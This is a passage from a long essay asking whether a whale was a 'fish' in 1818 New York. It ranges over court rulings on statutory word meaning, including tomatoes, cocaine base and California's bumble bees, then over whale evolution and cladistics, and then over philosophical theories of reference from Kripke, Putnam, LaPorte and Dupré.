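The tomato is an easier case than the whale. A fruit is a part of a plant, and a vegetable is a plant food that people eat in a certain way, so a tomato can be both. Botanists have no group called "vegetables" that excludes fruits. The Nixes needed the tomato to be a fruit *and not a vegetable*, but botany supported only the first claim. Judd had stronger support from science because, in Mitchill's zoology, an animal that was a mammal could not also be a fish.

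Gray's method would also have given mixed results in New York. He looked at what people called tomatoes and how they used them, and both supported classing them as vegetables. Most people called a whale a fish, which helps Maurice, but they used sperm oil and liver oil for different things, which helps Judd.

### Cocaine and mountain lions

Courts sometimes prefer the technical meaning. Under a federal law of 1986, a dealer faced at least ten years in prison for 50 grams of a substance containing "cocaine base" or 5 kilograms of ordinary powder cocaine. In *DePierre v. United States* (2011), the defendant argued that "cocaine base" meant crack, the drug that had most alarmed Congress. The Supreme Court gave the phrase its chemical meaning, which is cocaine in the form of a base. That includes coca paste and freebase as well as crack, but excludes the powder, which is a salt.

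The Court had good reasons to give "cocaine base" its chemical meaning. The phrase sounds like a chemical term, and Congress could have written "crack" if it meant only crack. Other forms of cocaine base can also be smoked, with the same fast and intense effect, so the chemical meaning covered drugs that cause similar harm.

Even here the justices did not follow the chemists entirely. To a chemist, cocaine is a base, so "cocaine base" is redundant. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that Congress had a reason to add "base", because people commonly call the powder "cocaine".

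"Fish oil" does not sound like a zoologist's phrase. If the 1818 legislature had ordered inspection of "oil from animals of the class Pisces", Mitchill would have been the right witness, and Judd would probably have won.

Courts sometimes read a scientific term more broadly than scientists do. California's Endangered Species Act allows the state to list a "species or subspecies". Mondaq's *Mountain Lions Protected Under The California Endangered Species Act* reports that the state's courts read this phrase to include a distinct population segment, which is a group of animals that biologists judge to be separate and significant. In February 2026 the state relied on this reading to list the mountain lions of southern and central California as endangered, though zoologists do not consider them a separate species. The courts relied on biologists to identify which animals needed protection, but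 did not hold the legislature to the biologists' definition of a species.

### Bumble bees

The same Act applies to any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant", a list that does not mention insects. In 2018 three conservation groups asked the state's Fish and Game Commission to list four species of bumble bee as endangered. The Commission made the bees candidates for listing, which made it illegal to harm them while the state decided. Almond growers and other farm groups sued.

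The Commission relied on a definition elsewhere in the state's Fish and Game Code, which says "fish" means "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian", or any part, spawn or ovum of one. Bees are invertebrates, but the trial judge thought the word clearly meant marine invertebrates here. Three judges of the California Court of Appeal disagreed and ruled for the Commission in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022).

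The judges accepted that people ordinarily use "fish" for animals that live in water. But when a legislature has given a word a technical definition, a court must apply it, and the groups listed in this definition include land animals such as pill bugs, which are crustaceans. The judges also held that courts should read conservation laws generously.

The judges relied most on the Trinity bristle snail, a land snail that the Commission had listed as rare in 1980. Under the Act of 1984, any animal already listed as rare would count as threatened. The Commission could have listed the snail only as a "fish", so the judges concluded that the legislature had approved of counting land animals as fish.

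The argument from the definition is fairly strong, but the argument from the snail is weaker than the judges thought. A clause that carries over old listings protects the snail whatever "fish" means. The definition also names molluscs, which include snails, so listing the snail does not show that the vaguer word "invertebrate" covers insects. The state office that reviews regulations made this distinction in 1980, when it accepted the snail but refused to let the Commission list butterflies.

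The legislative history is also awkward for the judges' reading. When the legislature added invertebrates to the definition in 1969, state agencies said this would help them regulate the harvest of starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms. The bill for the 1984 Act at first named invertebrates separately, but the Senate deleted the word, and a Senate committee stated in its analysis that the bill would exclude all invertebrates. The state wildlife department called the deletion minor, saying that "fish" already covered invertebrates. The judges agreed with the department and said the committee had been mistaken.

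They may have been right, but the deletion does not prove it, since senators might strike out a word because it is redundant or because they dislike its effect. Riker had the same difficulty interpreting the amended oil law.

In September 2022 the Supreme Court of California declined to hear the case. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye added that the refusal neither endorsed nor rejected the ruling, and predicted that some people would misread it as a decision that bumble bees are fish. TRT World's *Are bees fish?* had already reported that bees could legally be classified as fish, much as the Baltimore Patriot had announced in 1819 that a whale is a fish.

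The ruling still stands, but the bees are not on the final list. They became candidates again in September 2022. Flick (2025), writing for Defenders of Wildlife, one of the petitioners, expected a final decision soon. But according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *CESA News Archive*, the bees were still candidates in July 2026, when the state published new advice on avoiding harm to them. The National Law Review reports that the state must now review a butterfly as well.

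### Testing the New York case

Four features of these laws do most to explain why the courts chose different meanings.

| | Does the law define the word? | Who must follow it? | What is it for? | Does the trade have a settled usage? | Meaning applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | No | Importers | Revenue | Yes | Trade |
| Tomatoes | No | Importers | Revenue | None of its own | Ordinary |
| Cocaine | No | Everyone | Punishing drug dealing | Not at issue | Technical |
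| Bees | Yes | A state agency, then the public | Saving species | Not at issue | The statute's own |
| Fish oil | No | Oil dealers and their customers | Stopping the sale of bad oil | No | Unknown |

A statutory definition matters most in these cases. The California judges admitted that people don't ordinarily call bees fish, but applied the statute's definition anyway. The New York act of 1818 didn't define fish, so the court had to look elsewhere for the word's meaning.

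The next question is who has to obey the law. The oil act applied to people in the oil business, which counts against Mitchill's meaning but does not decide between Lee's and Captain Fish's.

Under Gray's rule, a word takes its ordinary meaning when the trade has no special one. If we treat a divided trade the same way, the jurors should have asked what "fish oil" meant in ordinary speech. The ordinary meaning favours Maurice, though less clearly than it favoured Hedden, because few people outside the business talked about fish oil, while everyone talked about fruit and vegetables.

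The tariff judges also had an easier choice because their laws named the alternatives. Smith's tea had to be either bohea or another black tea, and the tomatoes had to be classed as fruit or vegetables, so the court only needed to find the better fit. The oil act had no separate entry for whale oil. If Judd's casks did not count as fish oil, nobody had to inspect them.

The harm that a law targets can settle a doubtful case, but only if the court knows enough about that harm. The justices in *DePierre* knew that people smoked the other forms of cocaine base, whereas the New York jurors had no comparable evidence about whale oil. In the bee case, the law's purpose was clear but didn't help much. Saving species is as good a reason to protect bees as snails, yet the legislature had listed only some groups.

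On balance, the later cases help Maurice on the meaning of the word and Judd on the penalty. Gray's rule favors the ordinary meaning, and in ordinary speech a whale was usually a fish. But Story was reluctant to let a merchant lose his goods for using a word as his market did, and Judd had also followed the usage of at least his part of the market. *DePierre* is a reason not to rely too much on Story's reluctance, because the Court there adopted the broader meaning even though it brought a ten-year sentence.

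### Living with two meanings

None of these rulings conflicts with a scientific finding. Gray accepted that the tomato is botanically a fruit but still ruled against the Nixes. No discovery about the tomato's seeds would have changed his decision, though Congress could have reversed its effect by moving tomatoes to the free list. The federal Endangered Species Act covers arthropods, the group that includes insects, by name. A bumble bee can therefore be an arthropod under federal law and a fish under California law, and biologists don't have to choose between the two classifications.

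California defines a fish as "a wild fish" or one of several other animals, using the word in both senses in one sentence. The second "fish" must have its everyday meaning, or the definition would be circular, and readers understand it without difficulty. The definition does not apply where the context requires another meaning. The judges also declined to decide whether it applies in other parts of the code, so a bee could be a fish in one chapter but not in another.

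This does no harm as long as people can tell which meaning applies, but in California they often could not. The state's Attorney General wrote in 1998 that the Act did not cover insects, the US Fish and Wildlife Service said the same several times, and the state wildlife department sometimes agreed. A farmer reading the Act could likewise have concluded that it did not apply to bees.

The legislature could have prevented the confusion by leaving "invertebrates" in the 1984 bill. The department said the word was taken out because lawmakers would otherwise have had to add it to other lists of animals throughout the code. Its removal led to almost three years of litigation between farmers and conservationists over whether the state could treat a bee as a fish.

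## What evolutionary biology did to the category of fish

Mitchill's remark that a whale is "no more a fish than a man" combined two claims, that whales are mammals and that they are therefore not fish. Biologists since Darwin have found much stronger evidence that whales are mammals, but they have also found a reason to doubt that being a mammal rules out being a fish.

Charles Darwin explained in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) why sorting animals by the structure of their hearts and whether they produce milk gives better predictions than sorting them by where they live. Animals with a recent common ancestor inherit many features from it, including features that have little to do with one another, so we can infer a great deal about an animal from its relatives. After Darwin, the question of what kind of animal a whale is became partly a question about its ancestors.

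### Whales with legs

Early whales had legs. *New Protocetid Whale from the Middle Eocene of Pakistan* (2009) describes *Maiacetus*, a 2.6-metre whale that lived 47.5 million years ago, and concludes that it gave birth on land. It had hind legs with feet and toes, and its close relatives swam by pushing with their feet. Its long jaws and pointed front teeth suggest that it ate fish. By about 36.5 million years ago, whales such as the five-metre *Dorudon* had tiny hind legs, although *Evolution of the patellar sesamoid bone in mammals* (2017) notes that they still had kneecaps.

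Living whales begin to grow hind legs before birth. According to a February 2026 study of porpoise shoulders, *Age-dependent development and microarchitecture of the osteochondral unit of the humeral head*, the embryo forms buds for both pairs of limbs, but the hind pair stops developing because certain genes are suppressed.

Geneticists have started to look for the DNA changes that turned legs into flippers. In *A cetacean-specific CNE suppresses osteogenesis to drive appendicular modification* (September 2026), researchers gave mice a stretch of DNA found only in whales. The mice's limb bones changed in some of the ways whales' limbs had, but the mice did not grow flippers or lose their hind legs. The researchers think several genetic changes probably worked together with the different forces that act on a limb in water.

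### The whale's nearest relatives

Fossil whales with legs show that whales descended from land mammals, but not which ones. Palaeontologists long favoured the mesonychids, an extinct group with similarly simplified teeth. DNA comparisons pointed instead to the even-toed hoofed mammals, such as pigs, camels and cows.

*SINEs as Credible Signs to Prove Common Ancestry* (Nikaido, Nishihara and Okada, 2022) reviews some of the clearest DNA evidence, which comes from short sequences called SINEs. Cells occasionally copy a SINE and insert the copy somewhere else in their DNA, where it stays. A mammal's DNA has billions of places where a copy could land, so if two species have the same copy in the same place, they almost certainly inherited it from a common ancestor.

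Nikaido's group found three copies that whales share with hippos and ruminants (cows, deer and their relatives) but not with pigs or camels, and four more that only whales and hippos share. The ancestors of camels therefore branched off first, then those of pigs, then those of ruminants, which makes cows more closely related to whales than to pigs. Whales and hippos separated last.

This method can mislead if species separate quickly, while a new copy is still spreading through the population, because each new species may then keep or lose the copy by chance. Nikaido and colleagues mention that seven copies group humans with chimpanzees but one groups humans with gorillas. But the four copies that link whales and hippos all agree, and so do comparisons of much more DNA. *Phylogenomic Resolution of the Cetacean Tree of Life Using Target Sequence Capture* (2019) gives the same branching order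 and dates the split between whales and hippos to about 54 million years ago.

Palaeontologists could also check the DNA result against bones. Even-toed hoofed mammals have an unusual ankle bone, shaped like a pulley at both ends. If whales belong among them, whales that still had ankles should have had this bone. *Pakicetus*, one of the earliest known whales, had it, but the mesonychids did not. *Resolving the relationships of Paleocene placental mammals* (2015) credits early whale skeletons, and this bone in particular, with overturning the mesonychid theory.

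This is much better evidence than Mitchill had. The ankle bone and the SINEs have no obvious connection with milk or warm blood, or with each other, yet all four place the whale among the mammals.

Whales did not descend from hippos, however. *Postcranial anatomy of the Miocene hippopotamoids of Toros‐Menalla, Chad* (March 2026) traces hippos to an extinct group called the anthracotheres, probably to an African branch that lived between about 34 and 23 million years ago. Whales were already living in the sea by then. The two lineages most probably developed their dependence on water separately rather than inheriting it from a shared ancestor.

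### Why whales look like fish

Biologists call it *convergence* when different lineages separately evolve similar features, usually because the animals live in similar conditions. A whale resembles a trout mostly through convergence, and it resembles a cow mostly through common descent.

| Trait | Trout | Whale | Cow | Main reason for the whale's likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | Streamlined | Streamlined | Not streamlined | Life in water |
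| Front limb, outside | Fin | Flipper | Leg | Life in water |
| Front limb, inside | Fin rays | Arm and hand bones | Bones on the same plan | Descent |
| Hair | None | Almost none | Full coat | Life in water |
| Main bending of the back | Side to side | Up and down | Up and down | Descent |
| Milk | No | Yes | Yes | Descent |

The features that whales share with trout are useful to any large animal that swims, and fossils show that whales gained them gradually. Many of the features they share with cows don't particularly help at sea, and lungs are a serious disadvantage. A whale has to keep surfacing to breathe, which allowed whalemen to find it and get close enough to harpoon it. Its lungs make sense only as an inheritance from air-breathing ancestors.

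Whales and trout share a very distant ancestor that had fins and lived in water. But whales can't have kept that animal's shape, because their more recent ancestors walked on land. They lost the shape of a fish and later evolved something like it again.

Biologists' findings about the animals that everyone agreed were fish created a problem for Mitchill's second claim. Without those findings, he would have been right on both counts.

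### A tree of six animals

The tree below shows how six animals are related. Each number stands for the last ancestor shared by all the animals that branch off to its right.

```
1 ─┬─ shark
   └─ 2 ─┬─ trout
         └─ 3 ─┬─ lungfish
               └─ 4 ─┬─ human
                     └─ 5 ─┬─ cow
                           └─ whale
```

The more recently two animals shared an ancestor, the more closely related they are. A woman is more closely related to her sister than to her cousin, even if she looks more like her cousin, because sisters share parents, while cousins share only grandparents.

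By the same reasoning, the lungfish is more closely related to the cow than to the trout, even though it has fins and scales and lives in water. Its line meets the cow's at ancestor 3 but meets the trout's only at ancestor 2, which lived earlier. The trout is no more closely related to the lungfish than to the whale, because its line meets both of theirs at ancestor 2.

The position of the lungfish is the surprising part of the tree, and biologists long argued about it. Meyer, Schloissnig and colleagues (2021), in *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates*, compared 697 genes across ten vertebrates and found that lungfish are the closest living relatives of the land vertebrates, with a last common ancestor about 420 million years ago. A second comparison, which used DNA outside the genes, gave the same tree. *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb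 transition in vertebrates* (April 2026) reports that comparisons of how genes are arranged along the chromosomes also support this relationship.

A *clade* is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Any clade that contains the shark, the trout and the lungfish includes ancestor 1, so it also contains the human, the cow and the whale. Even without the shark, the smallest clade that contains both the trout and the lungfish starts at ancestor 2 and still includes the three mammals.

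If "fish" has to name a clade, and sharks, trout and lungfish are all fish, then whales and humans are fish too. Mitchill said that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. Under this definition his remark is still true, but only because both are fish.

Most people who use the word "fish" leave out the land vertebrates, which in this tree are ancestor 4 and its descendants. That makes "fish" a *paraphyletic group*, an ancestor with only some of its descendants. Whales and cows are then not fish, because both belong to the branch that zoologists removed. Mitchill's remark is also true on this definition, since neither a whale nor a man is a fish.

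The remark is false only if we group animals by how they live. To get a category that includes whales but not cows or humans, we would have to remove the whole branch of land vertebrates and then put back the ones that returned to the sea. This is understandable, but it ignores how the animals are related.

The tree also weakens one of Mitchill's arguments, though it doesn't affect his evidence from milk. He separated whales from fishes partly because whales have lungs, but Meyer and colleagues explain that a lungfish's lungs and ours have a common origin. The whale inherited its lungs from an ancestor that most people would have called a fish. Even the trout has a related organ, the gas-filled swim bladder that helps it float. *A single-cell atlas of West African lungfish respiratory system* (2023) finds broad similarities between the cells of swim bladders and lungs that point to a shared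 origin.

### What zoologists and fishery scientists mean by fish

Zoologists had a similar problem with the even-toed hoofed mammals. Once whales turned out to belong among them, the old group was paraphyletic, so zoologists added whales to it, and many now call it Cetartiodactyla. They could likewise add land vertebrates to the fish, but that would be a much bigger change. Nelson (2006), in *Fishes of the World*, a standard reference, counts 27,977 living species of fish and 26,734 of land vertebrates and their relatives, so the number of fish species would nearly double.

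Zoologists who classify strictly by descent do not use "fish" as a *taxon*, a named group in a biological classification. *Phylogenetic classification of bony fishes* (Betancur-R, Wiley and colleagues, 2017) places all land vertebrates inside Sarcopterygii, the lobe-finned fishes, along with the lungfish. Several large databases, including FishBase, have adopted this classification.

This kind of classification helps us trace how bodies changed and predict what is inside them. We call both carp and sharks fish, but Manera and Manera (2026), in *Advancing One Health Toxicology Through the Common Carp (Cyprinus carpio) Model*, point out that a typical bony fish is more closely related to a human than to a shark. They think shared ancestry helps explain why we can learn something about how poisons affect people from tests on carp.

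The philosopher Taylor (2019) concludes in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* that modern biology does not imply that whales are not fish, because it has no category of fish to exclude them from. This is true of classification by descent, but people who study fish still need a word for what they study, and the one they use excludes whales.

Nelson says he uses "fishes" for convenience and gives the group no rank. He defines fishes as aquatic vertebrates that have gills throughout life and whose limbs, if they have any, are shaped like fins. A lungfish qualifies because it has gills as well as lungs. A whale's flippers are shaped like fins, so it is excluded only because it has no gills. Limiting the group to the ray-finned fishes, which include trout, would have made it a clade but excluded sharks and lungfish.

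Definitions that mention temperature have more problems. One of the two definitions that the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa gives its students requires a fish's body temperature to vary with its surroundings, but some tuna and sharks keep parts of their bodies warm. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A fish is a fish, right?* avoids the problem by saying only that "most fish" are cold-blooded.

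People who manage fisheries often need a broader category, because boats and markets handle crabs and clams as well as cod. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization long used "fish" for aquatic animals in general in its reports, until it decided in 2022 that the word could mislead readers. Some in the industry say "finfish" to exclude shellfish, as ISSF's *Finfish* explains.

A broad definition of fish can exclude whales for reasons unrelated to anatomy. In its proposed rules for safe seafood, the US Food and Drug Administration (1994) defined "fish" to include shellfish and other aquatic animals, but excluded mammals because nobody in the country was processing or selling aquatic mammals commercially. That reason would not have applied in New York in 1818, when merchants were selling whale oil by the cask.

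Fishery specialists have also kept a broad sense of "fish oil", the phrase in the New York statute. A glossary from the US agency that manages sea fisheries, reproduced by GreenFacts, defines it as oil from the bodies or livers of "fish and marine mammals". This shows that people who know a whale is a mammal can still count its oil as fish oil, though it is not evidence of what the phrase meant in 1818.

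## Whether "fish" already excluded whales in 1818

Later discoveries in biology cannot show what a New Yorker in 1818 meant by "fish". If he called a whale a fish, he may have been wrong about the animal, in which case Mitchill corrected him. But he may have used "fish" for a group that does include whales. Mitchill would then only have told him how zoologists use the word, and he could have kept his own usage because he was not a zoologist.

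In "Fishy business" (2014), the philosopher R. M. Sainsbury treated the case as a paradox because he found both answers so plausible. Whales are not fish, so the people who called them fish seem to have been wrong. But many people at the time had a well-established use of "fish" for animals that spend their lives in the sea, and by that use they seem to have been right. Martí and Ramírez Ludeña (2020) also find both answers plausible, although they contradict each other. According to Phillips's *Cetacean semantics*, Sainsbury thought a solution would need "carefully formulated metasemantic principles", meaning principles about how words get their meanings.

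Phillips argues, in an abstract reproduced on PhilArchive's *Citations of: Fishy business*, that the real disagreement in court was about the intended meaning of "fish oil" in a statute, not about whether whales are fish. This explains the verdict well. But Mitchill swore that a whale is not a fish, and the whaleman James Reeves swore that people in his trade called it one, so we can still ask whether "a whale is a fish" was true when a New Yorker said it.

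### How samples could fix the meaning of "fish"

Philosophers who think ordinary speakers were mistaken usually rely on the *causal theory of reference*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. They were arguing against *descriptivism*, the view that a word applies to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind.

LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), illustrates the difference with *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Henry Fairfield Osborn, who published the name in 1905, gave it to the species of one particular fossil. A descriptivist would say that the name applies to whatever was 39 feet long, weighed ten tons, ate meat, had two puny forelimbs, and so on. But if palaeontologists found that the animal weighed only eight tons, they would correct the description and keep the name. LaPorte adds that the name works even if a biologist has only a fragment of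 a skeleton, or an untypical individual, and so cannot describe the species.

The causal theory has three steps. In the first, speakers attach a word to samples, as Osborn did. Nobody formally introduced an everyday word such as "gold", but people teach it by pointing to samples such as rings and coins.

The word then applies to everything that shares the underlying nature of the samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. For gold, it turned out to be the number of protons in each atom. Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that if Archimedes had come across another metal he couldn't tell from gold, he would have been wrong to call it gold.

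Finally, most speakers leave the hard cases to experts. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other people could tell the trees apart and he was willing to rely on them.

On this account, people attached the word "fish" to cod, herring and trout, and it came to cover whatever shares their nature. They guessed from the whale's outline that it had the same nature, but anatomists later found that it did not. On this view, "a whale is a fish" was false in 1818 and had been false for as long as English speakers had been saying it. Kripke uses this example in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), where he holds that a biologist who denies that whales are fish corrects the layman without needing a different concept of fish.

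This account explains how Mitchill could contradict a man who used "fish" to mean sea animals, which is puzzling under descriptivism. If the word simply meant whatever each speaker had in mind, the two men would have been talking about different things. The account also fits how people usually understand the correction. A child who hears that whales are not fish usually thinks she has learned a fact about whales, not a rule about a word.

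### Why fish fit the theory badly

The first difficulty is that whales may have been among the samples. The word "fish" is older than written English, so nobody knows what its first users pointed to. People on the coast would have seen porpoises as well as herring, and the word "porpoise" comes from the Latin words for "pig" and "fish". If porpoises were among the samples, it is hard to see how "fish" could have excluded them from the start.

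A defender of the theory can reply that a few bad samples don't change what a word applies to. If someone teaches the word "gold" with a tray of nuggets and one of them is fool's gold, the word still applies only to gold, because almost all the nuggets are gold. Similarly, a few porpoises among thousands of herring would not make "fish" apply to porpoises.

This reply works for gold because all the good nuggets share one obviously relevant nature. But a cod is at once a cod, a ray-finned fish, a vertebrate and a sea animal, and pointing at it doesn't show which of these kinds the word is meant to refer to. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as".

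LaPorte thinks that the qua problem has a solution for *T. rex*. Osborn's fossil was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, but Osborn said he was naming a species, and the fossil belonged to only one. That short description, together with the sample, is enough to determine what the name refers to. But nobody is known to have given such a description for "fish", and whether the word already excluded whales depends on which description is chosen.

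| What the typical samples share | Cod | Shark | Whale | Human | Clam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from the ancestor of all ray-finned fishes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Descent from the last common ancestor of cod and sharks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A backbone, and gills throughout life | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A life spent in water | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If common descent is what makes animals the same in nature, as many biologists and philosophers now think, the theory supports Kripke's answer only awkwardly. Every clade that contains both cod and sharks also contains whales, so if the layman was wrong to call whales fish, he was also wrong to call sharks fish.

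The only option in this table that includes sharks and excludes whales without listing exceptions is to define the hidden nature of fish as having a backbone and gills. That is close to how ichthyologists define fishes today, but it isn't clear why gills should count as the underlying nature and living in water should not. Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, notes that the lungfish *Protopterus* gets only 10 percent of its oxygen from the water through its shrunken gills. He doubts that it would stop being a fish if its descendants lost their gills. If he is right, even people who exclude whales do not treat gills as the essence of a fish.

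The theory's reliance on experts is also doubtful here. People who buy gold want an assayer to overrule them, because they could lose money on a ring that only looks like gold. Few people in 1818 had a comparable reason to let a naturalist overrule them about a whale. The writer in the New-Hampshire Gazette refused outright, calling the naturalists' opinion "stretching a point of learning to a dangerous length" in the passage that Cow Hampshire quotes.

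We can't tell from one newspaper paragraph how most people felt, and later experiments have tested deference to experts directly. But even a New Yorker who deferred to experts would have had a problem, because expert opinion had changed within a few generations. The best ichthyology of 1740 listed whales among the fishes. A defender of deference can say that what counts is the nature experts eventually find, rather than what they believe at the time, but experts who classify animals strictly by descent eventually stopped using "fish" as the name of a group.

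### LaPorte on refining a word

LaPorte disagrees with Kripke about whales, although he accepts the causal theory. He thinks samples help fix what a word refers to, but usually not so exactly that later scientists only have to find the answer. When scientists investigate the samples, they often find "many plausible candidates", and the people who introduced the word could not have chosen between them because they didn't know there was a choice. Scientists then refine the word. LaPorte concludes that biologists made "whales are mammals, not fish" true by *stipulation*, which means deciding how to use a word, rather than discovering that it had been true all along.

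Jade is a good example of such a choice. Dupré notes in *Scientific Classification*, citing LaPorte, that two quite different chemicals are called jade. Chinese carvers debated whether both were real jade and decided they were. A chemist could have shown the carvers that the stones differ, but that would not have settled whether to call both jade. If the carvers had kept the name for only one, they would not have been wrong about either stone.

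Peter Artedi's definition of "fish" shows that naturalists had a similar choice about whales. He widened it to keep whales in, and it is natural to say that he drew the boundary in a less useful place than Linnaeus later did. If Kripke is right, Artedi instead misunderstood what "fish" already meant, which is a less natural description. Artedi could have known everything Linnaeus knew about the heart of a whale and still kept his definition, though the resulting group would support fewer predictions.

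LaPorte's account is less convincing for everyday speech. It requires that earlier usage left open whether whales were fish, but many people called whales fish without hesitation. LaPorte can reply that their confidence doesn't show that usage had settled the question. Someone who believes that everything shaped like a fish also has a fish's organs has never had to decide whether shape and habitat matter more than organs. He may call a whale a fish with complete confidence and still have no settled rule for an animal with a fish's shape and habitat but not its organs.

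That answer works for someone who knew only the shape of a whale, but not for Oliver Goldsmith, who knew the anatomy and still chose to call whales fish. In a sentence that Dupré uses as an epigraph, Goldsmith says of the whale, the limpet, the tortoise and the oyster that since men have called them fishes, "it is wisest for us to conform". He treats the question as one about a name and lets common usage settle it, which nobody who thought that "fish" stood for a hidden nature would have done.

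### Dupré's change of mind

John Dupré, a philosopher of science at the University of Exeter, argued in "Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa" (1981) that everyday names for plants and animals often match no taxon. Botanists at that time put onions and garlic in the lily family, but gardeners would not have called an onion a lily. Ordinary speakers distinguish moths from butterflies, but no biological group contains all the moths and excludes the butterflies. If the things such a word names share no single nature, the second step of the causal theory cannot be applied.

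The word "whale" has the same problem. In *Are Whales Fish?*, taken from a longer 1999 essay, Dupré observes that people do not usually call dolphins and porpoises whales because they aren't big enough. Yet the other toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales. The sperm whale whose oil filled Judd's casks was therefore more closely related to a dolphin than to a right whale. In *Scientific Classification*, Dupré infers that science can't have discovered facts about what "whale" and "fish" refer to, since neither is a significant scientific term.

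Dupré's inference needs the further claim that ordinary speakers did not tie "fish" to gills or any other feature that whales lack. "Poison" does not name a chemical group either, but chemists and doctors can discover that something is poisonous. Likewise, if ordinary speakers had used "fish" to mean a water animal that breathes through gills, an anatomist could have discovered that whales are not fish, whether or not zoologists had any use for the word. There is good evidence that speakers in 1818 did not tie the word to such a feature, since people who knew that whales breathe air still called them fish.

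Dupré had earlier maintained that whales are still fish. He gave this up for a linguistic reason rather than a zoological one. Nearly all educated speakers today refuse to call a whale a fish, and he came to think that this settles what the word means. On his later view, whales used to be fish and stopped being so because people were "duped into changing that belief for bad reasons".

A better reason, he suggests, might be that people wanted to treat whales more kindly than fish, since many who will eat tuna are shocked by the offer of a whale steak. But he thinks whales stopped counting as fish long before many people minded eating them. For want of a better explanation, he supposes that people misunderstood the new zoology. They learned that whales are mammals and wrongly concluded that nothing can be both a mammal and a fish.

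Words often gain their meanings through mistakes, so a mistake can make a sentence true. The West Indies got their name because Columbus thought he had reached Asia, but anyone who now says Jamaica is in the West Indies is right. If enough people leave whales out of "fish" for long enough, the word excludes whales, however poor the original reason.

A better objection starts from Dupré's own suspicion that most people, if pressed, would say that scientists have found out what fish are and what whales are. If they mean it, they are deferring to science, and they might use the word "fish" differently if they learned that science has no such finding. But they seem more likely to keep using it as they do now. Someone who hears that a lungfish is more closely related to a whale than to a salmon may well be surprised but is unlikely to start calling whales fish. For most people, excluding whales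 has become part of how they use the word, which is what Dupré's argument requires.

Dupré's conclusion needs careful wording, because "whales were fish in 1818" uses "fish" in its modern sense and so is false if he is right about modern English. He can say only that the *sentence* "whales are fish" was true when people said it in 1818. Similarly, the King James Bible of 1611 could call an offering of flour a "meat offering" because "meat" then meant food in general, though flour was not meat in the modern sense.

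The philosopher Sawyer distinguishes words that come to be about a new subject, such as "meat", from words whose meaning shifts while their subject stays the same. Philosophers have put "fish" in the second group. This has some merit, since cod and herring were the standard examples of fish before and after the change, and people in both periods thought they were discussing the same animals. It also lets us say that Mitchill and his opponents really disagreed about how best to sort a set of animals they were all talking about. But it doesn't tell us who was right, because two people can talk about the same subject and still disagree about what it includes.

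### Four verdicts on one sentence

These arguments leave four possible verdicts on "a whale is a fish" as an ordinary New Yorker might have said it in 1818, each fitting a different pattern of usage.

- It was false then and is false now. We would expect people to take the sentence back when they learned about lungs and milk, and to say that they had been wrong. We would also expect them to let naturalists decide.
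- It was true then and is false now. People who knew the anatomy would have gone on calling the whale a fish without apology, and later speakers would have stopped.
- It was neither true nor false then. Competent speakers who knew all the facts would have hesitated or disagreed, and nothing in earlier usage would have shown which of them was right.
- It was true in one sense and false in another. Two uses would each have had regular users, and people who knew both could have said which they meant.

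Mitchill's concession that most English speakers call whales, crabs and clams fish does not by itself refute the first verdict, because most people can be wrong. If everyone in a town took a seam of fool's gold for gold, it would still be fool's gold. The use of "fish" for clams is stronger evidence against the verdict than the number of speakers. People who called a clam a fish can't have been inferring from its shape that it had the organs of a cod, so they may not have been inferring that about whales either.

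Some of this may have been loose usage. Dupré notes that most people today would firmly deny that starfish, crayfish or shellfish are fish, despite their names. A man in 1818 might have called clams "fish" at a market stall but denied that they were really fish when asked. Mitchill reported what people called these animals, and nobody seems to have asked whether they would say the same on reflection.

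The concession also counts against the view that the sentence was neither true nor false. If most speakers applied the word to whales as a matter of course, popular usage was fairly settled. But Mitchill, who knew that usage well, refused to follow it, and so did Captain Fish. A narrower use therefore also existed in 1818, and calling the sentence simply "true then" leaves it out. Naturalists had been using the word in this narrower sense for sixty years, and even Goldsmith, who rejected that sense, knew about it. Dupré reports that the Oxford English Dictionary gives both a popular sense, for any animal that lives only in the water, and a scientific one, for cold-blooded vertebrates with gills.

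James Reeves's testimony is the hardest to reconcile with a clear answer. He said that the trial itself had made him doubt whether a whale is a fish. Sampson probably reported this accurately, since he had no reason to invent a doubt that weakened his own witness.

If Reeves had used "fish" to mean any animal that lives in the sea, Mitchill's evidence should not have troubled him, because it gave him no reason to doubt that whales live there. His doubt about whether whales are fish suggests that he thought a naturalist might know better than he did what a fish is, which lends some support to Kripke and Putnam.

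But it is hard to say what Reeves could have discovered about whales in a New York courtroom. He had watched them come up to breathe, and he may well have seen milk when a crew cut up a nursing female. The trial more likely taught him that educated men refused to call the animal a fish. That may have made him wonder whether he had been using the word wrongly, or left him unsure which use a lawyer was asking about. He may also have realized that he had never decided whether to call an animal a fish if it lived in water but had lungs, which is the situation LaPorte describes.

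The evidence best supports the view that "a whale is a fish" was true in one sense of "fish" and false in another. Each sense had informed users, and the lawyers fought over which one the statute followed. A drawback of this view is that it implies Mitchill was wrong to think the popular sense was simply a mistake.

The meaning of "fish" could still be less settled for an individual speaker than in the language as a whole. Reeves's own use of the word may at some point have left open whether a whale was a fish, while Goldsmith's plainly settled it. Dupré's account of the later change is compatible with "fish" having had two senses in 1818. Speakers gradually dropped the popular sense, at least for whales, so almost everyone came to reject a sentence that had been true in that sense.

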